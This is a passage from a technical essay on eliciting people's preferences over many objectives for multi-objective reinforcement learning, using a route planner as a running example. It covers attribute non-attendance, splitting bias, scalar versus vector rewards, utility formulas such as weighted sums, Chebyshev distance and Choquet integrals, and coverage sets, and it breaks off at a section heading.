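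The sharpest drop came between four and five attributes, when realistic product labels first appeared. These labels added a lot of text at once, so the number of attributes may not be the only cause. People also missed fewer attributes than the table might suggest, an average of 0.45 per question, and many of those who missed something missed only one or two items.

But people have to see an attribute for both medicines to compare them on it. In the two questions with eight attributes, about 40% of people never looked at the price of the conventional medicine, so they could not have weighed it against the price of the alternative.

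Spinks and Mortimer also tested whether people kept to one strategy, by measuring how much the share of attributes each person saw varied from question to question. That share was constant for only ten of the 32 people. Since everyone saw every attribute in the easiest question, those ten presumably saw every attribute in every question, and the other 22 changed how much they looked at. The measure doesn't record which attributes a person looked at, so someone who saw price and side effects in one question, and dosage and warnings in another of the same length, would count as perfectly consistent.

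A second eye-tracking experiment, *Using eye-tracking to understand decision-making in conjoint experiments*, also found that when the table contained more attributes, people looked at more cells but a smaller fraction of the total. Their choices still remained "remarkably stable". People may mostly skip information they care little about. Spinks and Mortimer suggest that people can sometimes tell from an attribute's name that its value isn't worth reading.

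People can also look at an attribute and then not use it. *Effect of Level Overlap and Color Coding on Attribute Non-Attendance* estimated from choices, without eye tracking, that people used an average of two attributes when they compared health states that differed in five. Such estimates depend on a statistical model to tell an ignored attribute from one with a small weight. Contu's doctoral thesis raises the same problem for people's own reports, because an attribute that someone says they ignored may just have mattered less to them.

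### What skipped objectives do to the weights

Suppose a traveller has eight objectives, with weights of 0.25 for time, 0.20 for safety, 0.15 for cost and 0.08 for each of five others, including comfort and reliability. The traveller always considers only the first three when comparing routes. The answers then don't depend on the other five, so with enough answers the planner infers weights of 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25 for the first three and zero for the rest. The ratios between the first three are correct, but the planner would choose a route that is one point better on each of those three over a route that is two points better on each of the other five. The traveller's own weights favour the second route, by 0.8 to 0.6.

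More answers of the same kind would only make the planner more confident in its mistake. The planner could also reasonably infer that the traveller's weights are sparse, because someone who truly cares about only three objectives would give the same answers.

If the traveller instead looks at three of the eight objectives chosen at random each time, every objective influences three-eighths of the answers. When choices are close, all eight estimated weights shrink to about three-eighths of their true size. Their ratios remain correct, but the traveller appears less consistent. By the 1/λ² rule, the planner needs about (8/3)² ≈ 7 times as many answers.

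Real behaviour probably lies in between, with people looking at some objectives more often than others. In close choices, each weight shrinks roughly in proportion to how often the person looks at that objective. If the cautious driver always looks at safety but looks at cost only 60% of the time, the weights of 0.5 and 0.3 appear as 0.5 and 0.18. A point of safety then seems worth 2.8 points of cost instead of the true 1.67. Surveys that estimate willingness to pay are especially distorted when people skip prices, because every estimate is divided by the weight on price.

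Researchers can fit a model in which each person has some chance of ignoring each attribute. *Influence of non-attendance on choices with varying complexity* (2018), which combined eye tracking with a choice experiment, concluded that accounting for ignored attributes reduces the risk of overstating or understating their effect. Participants also ignored less when choosing between two options than between four. Spinks and Mortimer cite earlier work by Mylene Lagarde in which correcting for ignored attributes changed estimates of willingness to pay but not the model's predictions of behaviour.

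The right correction depends on why the person skipped the objective. If a traveller ignores scenery because they don't care about it, its true weight is zero and the planner should leave it there. But a traveller who skips reliability because the table is too long will still be annoyed when the car arrives late. The planner can't distinguish these cases from the choices alone, but it can by asking an easier question about reliability.

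### Biases in stated weights

The planner could avoid long comparisons by asking for the weights directly, but having more objectives can distort those answers too. When people divide a fixed total weight among objectives, they tend to give an objective more weight if it is split into two and the weights of the parts are added together. Decision analysts call this *splitting bias*.

It can arise when people start from equal weights and adjust too little. Suppose the commuter's true weights are 0.2 on safety and 0.5 on time, but the commuter moves only halfway from equal weights to the true ones. With four objectives, equal weights are 0.25 each, so the commuter reports 0.225 for safety and 0.375 for time. The planner then splits safety into passenger safety and pedestrian safety, each with a true weight of 0.1. Equal weights are now 0.2 each, so the commuter reports 0.15 for each kind of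 safety, or 0.30 in total, and 0.35 for time. A point of safety now appears to be worth 0.86 points of time, compared with 0.6 before the split and a true value of 0.4.

This pull towards equality could explain why the diabetes patients surveyed by Whichello and colleagues had nearly equal swing weights, although their true weights are unknown. Islam and colleagues describe another possible cause. In the research they review, people tended to treat whatever information they saw as relevant, presumably because someone had bothered to provide it. With either cause, whoever writes the list of objectives influences the weights, and a list with six items about safety and one about cost will favour safety.

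Choices between whole options may suffer less from splitting bias. Caussade and colleagues split travel time into components and found no systematic effect on willingness to pay, although they had not designed the experiment to test for this bias. However, people choosing between options tend to pay most attention to the first and last attributes in a table. A planner that always lists time first may therefore overestimate how much travellers care about time. Shuffling the order between questions spreads this extra attention over all the objectives.

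### Holding some objectives equal

A planner can make questions easier without dropping any of the k objectives by giving the two options the same score on most of them. Survey researchers call this *attribute overlap*. Jonker and colleagues tested it in a randomised experiment with 3,320 Dutch adults, who each answered up to 21 questions about which of two health states was better. Every description covered mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, each with five possible levels. Two groups saw pairs in which all five attributes could differ, and the other three groups saw pairs in which three of the five were always equal. Some groups also saw the levels in shades of purple, darker for worse health, or saw the differences highlighted.

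| Attributes held equal | Visual aid | Dropped out during the choices | Consistency (first group = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 13.7% | 1.00 |
| 0 | Shades of purple | 9.8% | 1.01 |
| 3 | None | 9.6% | 1.33 |
| 3 | Differences highlighted | 8.2% | 1.64 |
| 3 | Shades of purple | 7.3% | 1.67 |

Overlap alone made choices a third more consistent. Colour alone had almost no effect on consistency, but it doubled the gain from overlap. If people would otherwise pick the better option 80% of the time, overlap and colour together raise that to about 91%. Only the groups without overlap needed practice, answering less consistently in the first three questions than later on. No group showed signs of fatigue over the 21 questions.

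This is the best evidence that people choose less consistently when options differ in more ways. Every group read about the same five attributes, people were randomly assigned to groups, and the two groups without colour differed only in how many differences there were between the options. It doesn't show what happens when the list grows from five attributes to ten.

Overlap also made people use more of the attributes. In the related analysis of ignored attributes, Jonker and colleagues estimated that people used three of the five attributes when they had either overlap or colour, and four when they had both. When the attributes that usually decide a person's choice are equal, they have to consider the others. This also reduced the extra weight people gave to the first and last attributes in the table.

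The disadvantage of overlap is that each answer provides information about fewer weights. Under the Bradley–Terry model, when a choice is close, the total information an answer carries about the weights is proportional to λ², where λ measures the consistency of choices, times the sum of the squared differences between the options. If each differing attribute differs by one point and λ is 1, a question with five differences scores 5. Holding three attributes equal leaves two differences but raises λ to 1.33, for a score of 2 × 1.33² ≈ 3.5. Adding the shades of purple raises λ to 1.67 and the score to 2 × 1.67² ≈ 5.6. On these assumptions, overlap alone reduces the information per answer by about 30%, while overlap with colour increases it slightly.

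Jonker and colleagues tested only this amount of overlap and suspect a smaller amount would be more efficient. Their colour scheme also requires attributes with a natural order from bad to good, which the planner's scores from 0 to 10 have. Highlighting the differences works for any attribute, but it shifted people's emphasis slightly from moderate health problems to severe ones.

To use overlap, the route planner has to ask about invented routes, since real ones are rarely equal on most objectives. With eight objectives, it could vary two or three in each question and change which ones vary from question to question. The questions have to link all the objectives. If time only ever varied with safety, and cost only with comfort, no question would involve a choice between time and cost.

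### Leaving objectives out

A shorter list is even easier to read, but when the planner hides an objective, that is different from showing that the options are equal on it. People may guess the value of a missing objective from what they can see.

Suppose the planner hides safety from the cautious driver, who believes that expensive roads are safer. The driver assumes that a route scoring one point lower on cost scores half a point higher on safety. Each extra point on cost is worth 0.3 to the driver directly, but it also implies a loss of half a point of safety, which is worth 0.25. The driver's choices reflect only the difference of 0.05, so cost seems to matter little. If the planner later adds safety with a weight from another source but keeps the 0.05 for cost, it will choose routes that are far too expensive.

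Louviere and Islam tested for such changes with 64 separate surveys, 32 about pizzas and 32 about juices, each with a different set of attributes and 18 respondents. They compared willingness to pay because λ cancels out of it, so differences in consistency between the surveys could not distort the comparison. For every attribute, the estimates varied far more between surveys than sampling error alone would explain. For pizzas, the estimates for crust and delivery time depended especially on which other attributes were present. For juices, the estimate for the percentage of real fruit was the most affected, and mentioning the packaging changed many of the other estimates.

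Each survey had only 18 people, so some extreme values are unsurprising, particularly because a ratio becomes very large when the weight on price is close to zero. The stronger evidence is that the estimates changed systematically depending on which attributes were present. Islam and colleagues also found signs in their own data that students guessed missing information. The students were less likely to buy a juice when the description omitted the percentage of real fruit, perhaps because they assumed it was low.

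The stable estimates of Bansak and colleagues don't contradict this. The researchers deliberately added attributes that people did not associate with the ones of interest, so including or omitting them gave people little reason to change their guesses about anything else. Leaving out scenery is therefore less risky for a planner than leaving out safety if travellers see no connection between scenery and the other objectives, even if they care about both.

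Recent medical surveys cover many attributes by including only some of them in each question. *Patient preferences for inflammatory bowel disease treatments*, a protocol for a global survey, has 14 attributes and includes four in each question. *Analysis of patients preferences in type 2 diabetes mellitus second-line drug treatment* describes a survey with eight attributes that compares five in each question. The researchers displayed the other three above the question with the same values for every treatment, such as no change in weight, so patients did not have to guess whether the more effective drug would also make them gain weight.

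## Choosing the objectives and the formula that combines them

A designer must choose the objectives and the formula that combines them before elicitation can begin. The earlier counts are for a weighted sum, which leaves k−1 weights to learn. Other formulas can describe preferences that a weighted sum can't, but some need far more answers.

### Whether to separate the objectives at all

A designer could also give the system a single reward instead of a list of objectives. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that maximising a reward is enough to produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. For example, a kitchen robot that only had to maximise cleanliness would need to recognise utensils, remember where they go and persuade children to make less mess. The reward is a scalar, a single number at each step, which they say can represent weighted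 combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. They treat learning with several objectives as a special case whose solutions don't usually generalise.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, agree that a scalar reward can produce some abilities, such as imitation, but argue that it can't represent every preference. They think scalar rewards are a special case of vector rewards, while Silver and colleagues hold the reverse. A scalar reward is a reward vector with k = 1, so a method that works for any k also works for a scalar. They add that a system trained on a scalar reward can't adapt quickly when priorities change, because it never learned how its actions affect each objective.

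Separate objectives also make decisions easier to explain. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has broken a vase. If it learned from a scalar reward, it can only report that swerving would have lowered its expected value by, say, 3.451. With separate objectives, it can report that swerving would have saved the vase but made a collision with the family dog 0.5% more likely. The owner can then tell whether the robot overestimated the risk to the dog or gave it too much weight.

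Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert make a similar case for multiple objectives in an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. One reader replied that any formula applied to a value vector produces one number, so the method is ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated objective. But the reader still wanted to keep the vector, because people can inspect it and change the formula while the system is running. Being able to change the formula matters most for a planner with many users, because the planner can learn once how each route scores and then apply any traveller's weights.

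### What one reward can express

The reader's objection is correct only if the reward can depend on enough information. Reinforcement learning normally uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state and action.

Suppose a trip passes two junctions, each with a toll road and a free road, and the traveller has a voucher for one toll that expires today. The traveller is happy to use the toll road at either junction, but not at both or neither. Let t₁ and f₁ be the rewards for the toll road and the free road at the first junction, and t₂ and f₂ those at the second. To make both acceptable policies optimal, the designer needs

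t₁ + f₂ = f₁ + t₂ = the highest possible total

The two unacceptable policies earn t₁ + t₂ and f₁ + f₂. Together they earn exactly as much as the two acceptable ones. Since neither can exceed the highest total, both must equal it, so the reward does not rule them out.

The structure of this example comes from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate its general result informally: in any finite decision process, there is some set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can separate from the rest. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that several rewards, each with a minimum level, can separate them. In the voucher example, one reward counts tolls and must total at least 1, and the other counts them negatively and must total at least −1. Miura proves that this works for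 any set of deterministic policies, as long as no acceptable policy behaves identically to an unacceptable one. A single reward would also be enough if the state recorded whether the traveller had already used the voucher.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) want the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one, because in complex problems a system rarely finds the best policy and has to choose between imperfect ones. They prove that if one Markov reward reproduces a ranking based on k objectives, then a weighted sum of the k rewards reproduces it too. If no weighted sum can reproduce a ranking, then no single Markov reward can either. John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem in 1955 about combining the preferences of several people.

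Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out which preferences a scalar reward can represent. If the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, four conditions from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice are enough:

- *Completeness*: the person can judge any two options, even if only to call them equally good.
- *Transitivity*: the preferences contain no cycles.
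- *Independence*: mixing the same third option into both alternatives, with the same probability, doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A Markov reward requires a fifth condition, which is that adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

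Limits on an average can violate independence. Bowling and colleagues give an example with abstract actions, which we can illustrate with a taxi company that wants the highest average profit as long as its safety score averages at least zero. Driving fast brings a profit of 1 and a safety score of −1. Driving slowly brings a profit of 0 and a safety score of 1. A mixed plan, with fast driving on half the days and slow driving on the others, averages a profit of 0.5 and a safety score of 0. The company prefers this to driving fast every day, which breaks the limit. Now suppose that it replaces half the days in both plans with slow driving. The mixed plan then averages a profit of 0.25 and a safety score of 0.5, while the fast plan averages 0.5 and 0. Both meet the limit, but the fast plan is more profitable, so the company's preference reverses.

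Having many objectives therefore does not by itself rule out a scalar reward. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes the same point about animals with several drives. A fixed formula can combine the drives into one number, but this may not work for a goal such as gathering food while keeping risk within a limit.

### Weighted sums and curved scores

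A weighted sum fixes the rate at which one objective trades for another. If the commuter would give up 2.5 points of cost for a point of time on a slow route, they must accept the same trade on a fast one. Hayes and colleagues consider this realistic when the objectives are amounts of goods traded on an open market, since each good has a price.

It can be a poor assumption for other preferences. Suppose three routes have these scores for time and safety:

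- a fast, dangerous route: (10, 0)
- a slow, safe route: (0, 10)
- a compromise: (4, 4)

With a weight of w on time, the first route has a utility of 10w and the second 10(1−w). At least one of these is always 5 or more, while the compromise has a utility of 4, so no weights select the compromise even though no other route dominates it. Such options lie in a *concave* part of the Pareto front, where the front bends inwards. If a traveller always chooses the compromise, the planner can only treat the choices as mistakes.

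One remedy is to transform each score before adding:

u(V) = w₁f₁(V₁) + … + w_kf_k(V_k)

With square roots and weights of 0.5, the first two routes each have a utility of 1.58 and the compromise has a utility of 2, because square roots give each further point less value than the one before. If each of k objectives has a curve with one unknown shape parameter, there are 2k−1 numbers to learn, or 19 for ten objectives. Smith and colleagues use a curve with diminishing returns for gains and exponentially growing penalties for losses. They want the system to avoid serious harm on any objective without refusing to act whenever there is a trade-off.

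### Distance to an ideal point

Another approach measures how far an option falls short of an ideal point z. The weighted *Chebyshev distance* counts only the worst shortfall:

D(V) = max over i of wᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ)

The planner chooses the option with the smallest distance. With z = (10, 10) and equal weights of 0.5, both extreme routes have a distance of 5 and the compromise has a distance of 3, so the planner chooses the compromise.

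Suitable weights can select any option on the Pareto front if the ideal is better than that option on every objective. Weights proportional to 1/(zᵢ − Vᵢ) make all the option's weighted shortfalls equal. Another option could then come as close to the ideal only if it were at least as good on every objective. It would have to match the first option on every objective, because no option dominates one on the Pareto front.

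The formula requires k−1 weights if the ideal is known, for instance because the planner uses the top of each scale. If the person has to specify the ideal, they must provide k more numbers. One weakness of the formula is that it can produce ties. With equal weights, for example, (4, 9) and (4, 4) are equally far from the ideal (10, 10). Designers can break such ties by adding a small multiple of the weighted sum of shortfalls to the formula.

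Weights mean different things in a Chebyshev formula and in a weighted sum. With the commuter's weights of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 and an ideal of 10 on every objective, the Chebyshev distances are 1.6 for the toll road, 1.2 for the motorway and 3.0 for the back roads. The planner would take the motorway, although the commuter prefers the toll road. A designer who changes the formula therefore has to learn the weights again.

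### Weights by rank

Ordered weighted averaging, which Baak and colleagues used in their simulations, also favours balanced options. Its formula is

u(V) = w₁V₍₁₎ + w₂V₍₂₎ + … + w_kV₍k₎

where V₍₁₎ is the option's lowest score and V₍k₎ its highest. The weights sum to 1, so there are k−1 numbers to learn. Equal weights give the plain average, and a weight of 1 on the lowest score makes utility depend only on the worst objective. In the three-route example, the compromise wins if the weight on the lower score is above 0.6.

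If the weights never increase from the worst score to the best, shifting points from a higher score to a lower one can't reduce utility, as long as the higher score doesn't end up below the other. This condition also makes the best option easier to compute, because if choosing an option is a linear optimisation problem, it remains one under this formula.

The weights apply to ranks, so swapping the toll road's scores of 6 for safety and 2 for cost would not change its utility. To represent a person who cares more about safety than cost, the formula needs a second set of weights for the objectives, which brings the total to 2(k−1), or 18 for ten objectives. Scores also have to be comparable across objectives, because the formula treats a 4 for comfort as worse than a 5 for safety.

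### Thresholds and priorities

When a person insists on minimum scores, a designer can rank the objectives by priority and give each one except the last a threshold cᵢ. The planner first compares options on min(V₁, c₁), so scores above the threshold count as equal. It breaks ties with min(V₂, c₂) and continues down the ranking, comparing the last objective without a threshold. For ten objectives, the person has to supply a ranking and nine thresholds.

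Suppose the commuter wants a safety score of at least 6 and then the fastest route. The planner chooses the toll road, which has a safety score of exactly 6. If a new estimate lowers that score to 5.9, the planner switches to the back roads, which are five points slower. Such a small change would barely affect a weighted sum. Smith and colleagues found that a softer trade-off can also help with learning. In the simulated task BreakableBottles, a system that continuously balanced safety and performance solved the problem faster than one that first had to reach a safety threshold.

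Without thresholds, the rule is *lexicographic*, like the order of words in a dictionary, and the second objective matters only when options tie on the first. This rule violates continuity because it rejects a faster trip if there is any chance, however small, that the trip will be less safe. In the 1950s, mathematician Melvin Hausner dropped continuity and obtained utilities that are vectors, compared one component at a time in order. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) extends this result to decisions that unfold over many steps.

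Vamplew and colleagues cite lexicographic order as a preference that no scalar can represent. But *VSPO* (2026) proves that a weighted sum can still find the best of a finite set of options. If safety comes first and time second, the back roads are the best of the four routes. The toll road is five points faster but one point less safe, so the back roads have the higher weighted sum whenever safety has more than five times the weight of time. The necessary weight depends on the options. If a new route scored 9 for time and 6.99 for safety, safety would need more than 500 times the weight of time.

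Formulas that switch at a threshold can also have unintended effects. *EvoIdeator* (2026) used a checklist of nine yes-or-no items, five primary and four secondary, to train a language model to write research ideas. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number of all items it meets. An idea that meets three primary and all four secondary items earns 7. If it also met a fourth primary item, its reward would fall to 4.

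### Interactions between objectives

In all these formulas, each objective has at most a weight, a curve, a target or a rank. The *Choquet integral*, named after the French mathematician Gustave Choquet, assigns a weight μ(S) to every set S of objectives. The empty set has a weight of 0, the full set has a weight of 1, and adding an objective never lowers the weight. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest and V₍₀₎ = 0,

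u(V) = Σᵢ (V₍ᵢ₎ − V₍ᵢ₋₁₎) μ(Aᵢ)

where Aᵢ is the set of objectives from the i-th lowest score upwards. The formula starts with the level that all objectives reach, then adds each further rise multiplied by the weight of the objectives that share it.

Suppose a traveller thinks a fast route is worth little unless it is also reliable. Time and reliability each have a weight of 0.3 on their own, but together they have a weight of 1. A route that scores 9 for time and 3 for reliability has a utility of 3 × 1 + 6 × 0.3 = 4.8, while a route that scores 6 on both has a utility of 6. A weighted sum with equal weights would rate the two routes the same. When two objectives overlap, as road surface and comfort can, their joint weight is less than the sum of their separate weights.

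The Choquet integral is a weighted sum if the weight of each set of objectives is the sum of its members' weights, and an ordered weighted average if the weight depends only on the set's size. The general form needs a weight for every set except the empty and full ones, which is 2^k − 2 weights for k objectives, or 1,022 for ten.

A common compromise allows interactions only between pairs:

u(V) = Σᵢ aᵢVᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ aᵢⱼ min(Vᵢ, Vⱼ)

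The coefficients sum to 1, and further conditions ensure that a higher score never lowers utility. A positive aᵢⱼ means that the two objectives are worth more together, and a negative one means that they overlap. Ten objectives have 10 single coefficients and 45 pair coefficients, which leaves 54 numbers to learn because the sum is fixed.

### A flexible function

A designer can also avoid choosing a formula and assume only that utility is *monotone*, meaning that a higher score never makes an option worse. A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions, and one common version describes how similar the utilities of two options are likely to be:

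Cov(u(V), u(V′)) = s² exp(−Σᵢ (Vᵢ − V′ᵢ)² / 2ℓᵢ²)

Here s sets how much utility varies overall, and ℓᵢ sets how quickly it can change along objective i. The process isn't automatically monotone, but Zintgraf and colleagues used such a process to learn utility from comparisons and built in monotonicity with suitable priors and artificial data.

With enough answers, such a function can approximate any of the continuous formulas above. It has no fixed number of parameters, and what it can learn depends on how well the answers cover the possible scores. With three levels per objective, there are 81 combinations for four objectives and 59,049 for ten. The planner doesn't have to ask about all of them, because nearby options have similar utilities, but the answers will provide little information about combinations far from any question.

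| Formula | Numbers to learn | k = 4 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | k−1 | 3 | 9 | 19 |
| Weighted sum of curves, one shape parameter each | 2k−1 | 7 | 19 | 39 |
| Chebyshev distance, known ideal | k−1 | 3 | 9 | 19 |
| Chebyshev distance, unknown ideal | 2k−1 | 7 | 19 | 39 |
| Thresholds with a priority order | k−1 and the order | 3 | 9 | 19 |
| Ordered weighted average | k−1 | 3 | 9 | 19 |
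| Choquet integral, pairs only | k(k+1)/2 − 1 | 9 | 54 | 209 |
| Choquet integral, general | 2^k − 2 | 14 | 1,022 | 1,048,574 |
| Gaussian process | No fixed number | – | – | – |

If each number in the formula takes four error-free answers to estimate, as in the earlier count, ten objectives require 36 answers with a weighted sum, 216 with pairwise interactions and 4,088 with a general Choquet integral. The rule that higher scores never hurt would make some of these answers unnecessary, but few people would answer even 216 questions about their commute.

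A planner can check whether it needs the extra numbers by asking about the same trade-off in different circumstances. If a traveller would give up two points of cost to raise time from 3 to 4 but not from 8 to 9, the time score needs a curve. If the answer changes with the level of safety, even though both options are equally safe, then safety interacts with time or cost. A weighted sum with a few such corrections is usually a better start than a formula with every possible interaction.

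### Utility of the average and average utility

When outcomes are uncertain, the designer also has to decide whether to apply the formula before or after averaging. Let G be the vector of total rewards from a single trip. A planner can maximise either of these:

u(E[G]), the utility of the expected result

E[u(G)], the expected utility of the result

Researchers call the first *scalarised expected returns* and the second *expected scalarised returns*. They are equal for a weighted sum but can differ widely for other formulas. Suppose utility is min(v₁, v₂), and a fair coin flip gives either (10, 0) or (0, 10). The expected result is (5, 5), which has a utility of 5. But each result has a utility of 0, so the expected utility is 0. The coin flip is therefore better than a guaranteed (4, 4), which has a utility of 4, by the first criterion but much worse by the second.

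*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) recommends the first criterion when a person cares about the average over many repetitions, and the second when the result of a single repetition matters. Hayes and colleagues illustrate this with a commuter. Early days can make up for late ones if the employer is flexible, but if every late arrival brings a fine, the planner has to judge each trip separately. The distinction also applies to the earlier choice between driving to the airport and taking the subway. For a traveller who must arrive within 90 minutes, the drive succeeds nine times out of ten and the subway always does, so a planner that judges each trip separately needs no further objective.

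The choice of criterion also affects the debate about scalar rewards. Expected utility satisfies the four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern, so one scalar reward can represent it if the reward may depend on the past. Bowling and colleagues set the reward for each step equal to the change in utility that the step causes. The planner must then add the running totals of all k objectives to the state. Skalse and Abate prove that without these totals, a Markov reward can't express aversion to risk in the total reward, so whether the claim by Silver and colleagues about attitudes to risk holds depends on what the state includes.

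Remembering the past may not help when the objective is the utility of the average outcome. Suppose the utility is min(v₁, v₂). A certain (10, 0) and a certain (0, 10) are both worth 0, but a fair coin flip between them averages (5, 5), which is worth 5. A system that maximises the expected value of a scalar can't reproduce this preference, because it can never value a lottery above its best outcome.

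The planner can also go back to weighted sums here if policies may randomise and only averages matter. Hayes and colleagues explain that mixtures of policies that are each best for some weighted sum are then enough for every increasing utility function. The compromise at (4, 4) becomes unnecessary, because alternating between the extreme routes averages (5, 5). Randomising isn't always acceptable, though. Hayes and colleagues expect patients to object if a system picks their medicine at random.

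Expected utility makes planning harder because the best next step depends on what has already happened. A traveller with utility min(v₁, v₂) and running totals of 3 and 8 benefits only from raising the first total, but would benefit only from raising the second if the totals were 8 and 3. The *Bellman equation*, which most reinforcement learning methods use to plan one step at a time, therefore holds only if the state includes these totals.

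Questions to the user have to match the chosen criterion. If the planner shows only average scores, the coin flip and a certain (5, 5) look identical, so the answers can't reveal whether the user prefers one to the other. A planner that judges single trips should show the possible results and their probabilities.

### Merging objectives

The other way to reduce the number of answers is to reduce k by merging objectives. Merging is safe when the trade-off between two objectives is already known. Tolls and fuel both cost money, so a planner can add the two costs for anyone who doesn't care what the money pays for. Merging is also safe for a weighted sum when two objectives always rank the available policies the same way. Skalse and Abate call such objectives *equivalent* rewards. If emissions are proportional to fuel use, for example, the planner needs only the combined weight of the two.

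A strong correlation between two objectives is not enough to justify merging them. Fast roads tend to be comfortable, so a planner might merge time and comfort into one score. This works until a fast road with a terrible surface opens, and the planner then has to assume a trade-off between time and comfort that no traveller gave.

Merging objectives can also hide where the effects occur. Hayes and colleagues describe a traffic system with a single objective for pollution, which counts a unit of pollution as equally bad everywhere. After a map shows high levels around a school, the designers split the objective into overall pollution and pollution in sensitive areas.

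### Arranging objectives in a tree

A designer can split ten objectives into groups of three, three and four. The planner combines the scores within each group and then combines the three group scores. With weighted sums, the groups need 2, 2 and 3 independent weights and the top level needs 2, for a total of 9, the same as without grouping. However, the questions are easier because each involves at most four items.

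Grouping the objectives saves numbers when the formula is more complicated. With pairwise interactions, the groups need 5, 5 and 9 numbers and the top level needs 5, for a total of 24 instead of 54. With a general Choquet integral, the groups need 6, 6 and 14 numbers and the top level needs 6, for a total of 32 instead of 1,022.

The tree assumes that trade-offs within a group don't depend on anything outside it. If road surface and noise are under "comfort" and time is under another heading, the tree assumes the traveller weighs surface against noise in the same way on a ten-minute trip as on a three-hour one. Someone who tolerates bumps only on short trips doesn't fit this tree. The designer could move time into the comfort group, but would then have to assume that time doesn't interact separately with objectives in the other groups.

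### Dropping differences that don't affect the choice

If every available policy has the same score on an objective, that objective adds the same amount to each policy's weighted sum, so the planner can ignore it even if the person cares about it a great deal. If the scores differ slightly and the planner ignores the objective, the weighted sum of the policy it chooses falls below the best available by at most the objective's weight times the range of its scores. For example, if all routes score between 6.0 and 6.2 for safety and the cautious driver gives safety a weight of 0.5, the difference is at most 0.1.

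The same idea applies to combinations of objectives. Of the four routes to the airport, only three are on the Pareto front. Their differences in utility depend on two quantities:

toll road minus motorway: w₁ + 2w₂ − 4w₃ + 2w₄

back roads minus motorway: −4w₁ + 3w₂ + w₃ + w₄

For the commuter, these are 0.3 and −1.1, so the toll road is best. The planner doesn't have to know the individual weights. In general, n policies differ in at most n−1 independent directions, so three routes leave only two quantities to learn, even with ten or twenty objectives. When there are many policies, *principal component analysis* can find the directions in which their scores vary most, and the planner can drop the rest. This method selects directions only by how much the scores vary, so a designer has to check that the dropped differences are small even for someone who puts high weights on them.

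Dropping directions in this way assumes a weighted sum. If utility is instead the lowest score, a comfort score of 3 on every route limits every route's utility to 3, and differences in other scores above 3 don't affect utility. The planner also needs the value vectors of the available policies before it chooses its questions. The list of policies has to stay the same, because a new road may differ from the others in a direction the planner never asked about.

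## Asking before, during or after training

A planner can ask about a traveller's preferences before it trains a policy, after it has trained many policies, or in rounds during training. The timing affects how many questions the traveller must answer and how much computation the planner needs.

### Three orders of work

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) classified problems by when the weights become known. If they are known from the start, the planner needs only one policy. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a traveller with a fixed arrival time, means of transport and budget. When the traveller can't state such preferences, the planner has to learn them from questions about imagined routes, which may not involve the same trade-offs as the real ones. By the earlier count, this takes 12 error-free answers for four objectives. If the traveller's preferences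 change later, the planner has to train again.

The planner can instead train a *coverage set*, which contains a best policy for every utility function the traveller might have. For weighted sums, the toll road, the motorway and the back roads form a coverage set, and the traveller can find a favourite among them with two comparisons. Choosing from 1,000 policies takes at least 10 comparisons. The traveller compares only trained policies, so they never have to answer questions about trade-offs that none of those policies offers.

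Sometimes the weights become explicit after training, for example when they are market prices, and the planner looks up the best policy for them. In other cases people choose a policy directly and never state any weights. Hayes and colleagues suggest this for a reservoir with many stakeholders, where a local council could make the choice. They also recommend a coverage set when preferences change over time, as a country's military priorities may after an election, because retraining would mean a period of poor decisions while the system adapts.

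The third approach alternates between training and asking. In Hayes and colleagues' example, a traveller can easily state preferences about cost and travel time but not about comfort or reliability. The planner shows possible journeys while it is still learning, and the traveller ranks them.

| When the planner asks | What it trains | What it asks | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | One policy | Enough to learn the utility function | One person with clear, stable preferences |
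| After training | A coverage set | Enough to choose among the policies | Many users, or changing preferences |
| During training | Policies near the current favourite | A few questions per round | One person with unclear preferences, when a full coverage set is too expensive |

### Building a coverage set

The simplest way to build a coverage set for weighted sums is to choose many weight vectors and train a policy for each. With weights in steps of 0.1 that sum to 1, the number of weight vectors is

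(k + 9)! / (10! (k − 1)!)

| Objectives (k) | Weight vectors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11 |
| 4 | 286 |
| 5 | 1,001 |
| 10 | 92,378 |
| 20 | 20,030,010 |

If each policy took an hour to train, ten objectives would take more than ten years on one machine. A few questions before training can reduce this. If the planner learns that safety has a weight of at least 0.3, only 11,440 of the 92,378 vectors remain. If time also has a weight of at least 0.2, the number falls to 2,002.

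A grid can also miss a policy that is best only for weights between two grid points, and many grid points lead to the same policy. *Linear support* methods avoid both problems by using the policies found so far to choose each new weight vector. Suppose that only time and cost matter in the route example, and w is the weight on time. The planner first solves the two extreme cases and finds the toll road for w = 1 and the back roads for w = 0. Their utilities are 2 + 7w and 7 − 3w, which are equal at w = 0.5. The planner then solves for that weight and finds the motorway, which has a utility of 7 there, while the other two have 5.5.

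The motorway ties with the toll road at w = 0.8 and with the back roads at w = 0.2. Solving the problem at these two points finds no better policy, so the set is complete after five solutions instead of eleven. The planner can stop because the highest achievable utility is a convex function of the weights, so if no policy beats the current set at the tie points, none can beat it between them.

With more objectives, the planner has to search a space with k−1 dimensions for the points where several policies tie, and there can be very many of these points. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, found a linear support method computationally intractable in their tasks with more than three objectives.

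### One network for all weights

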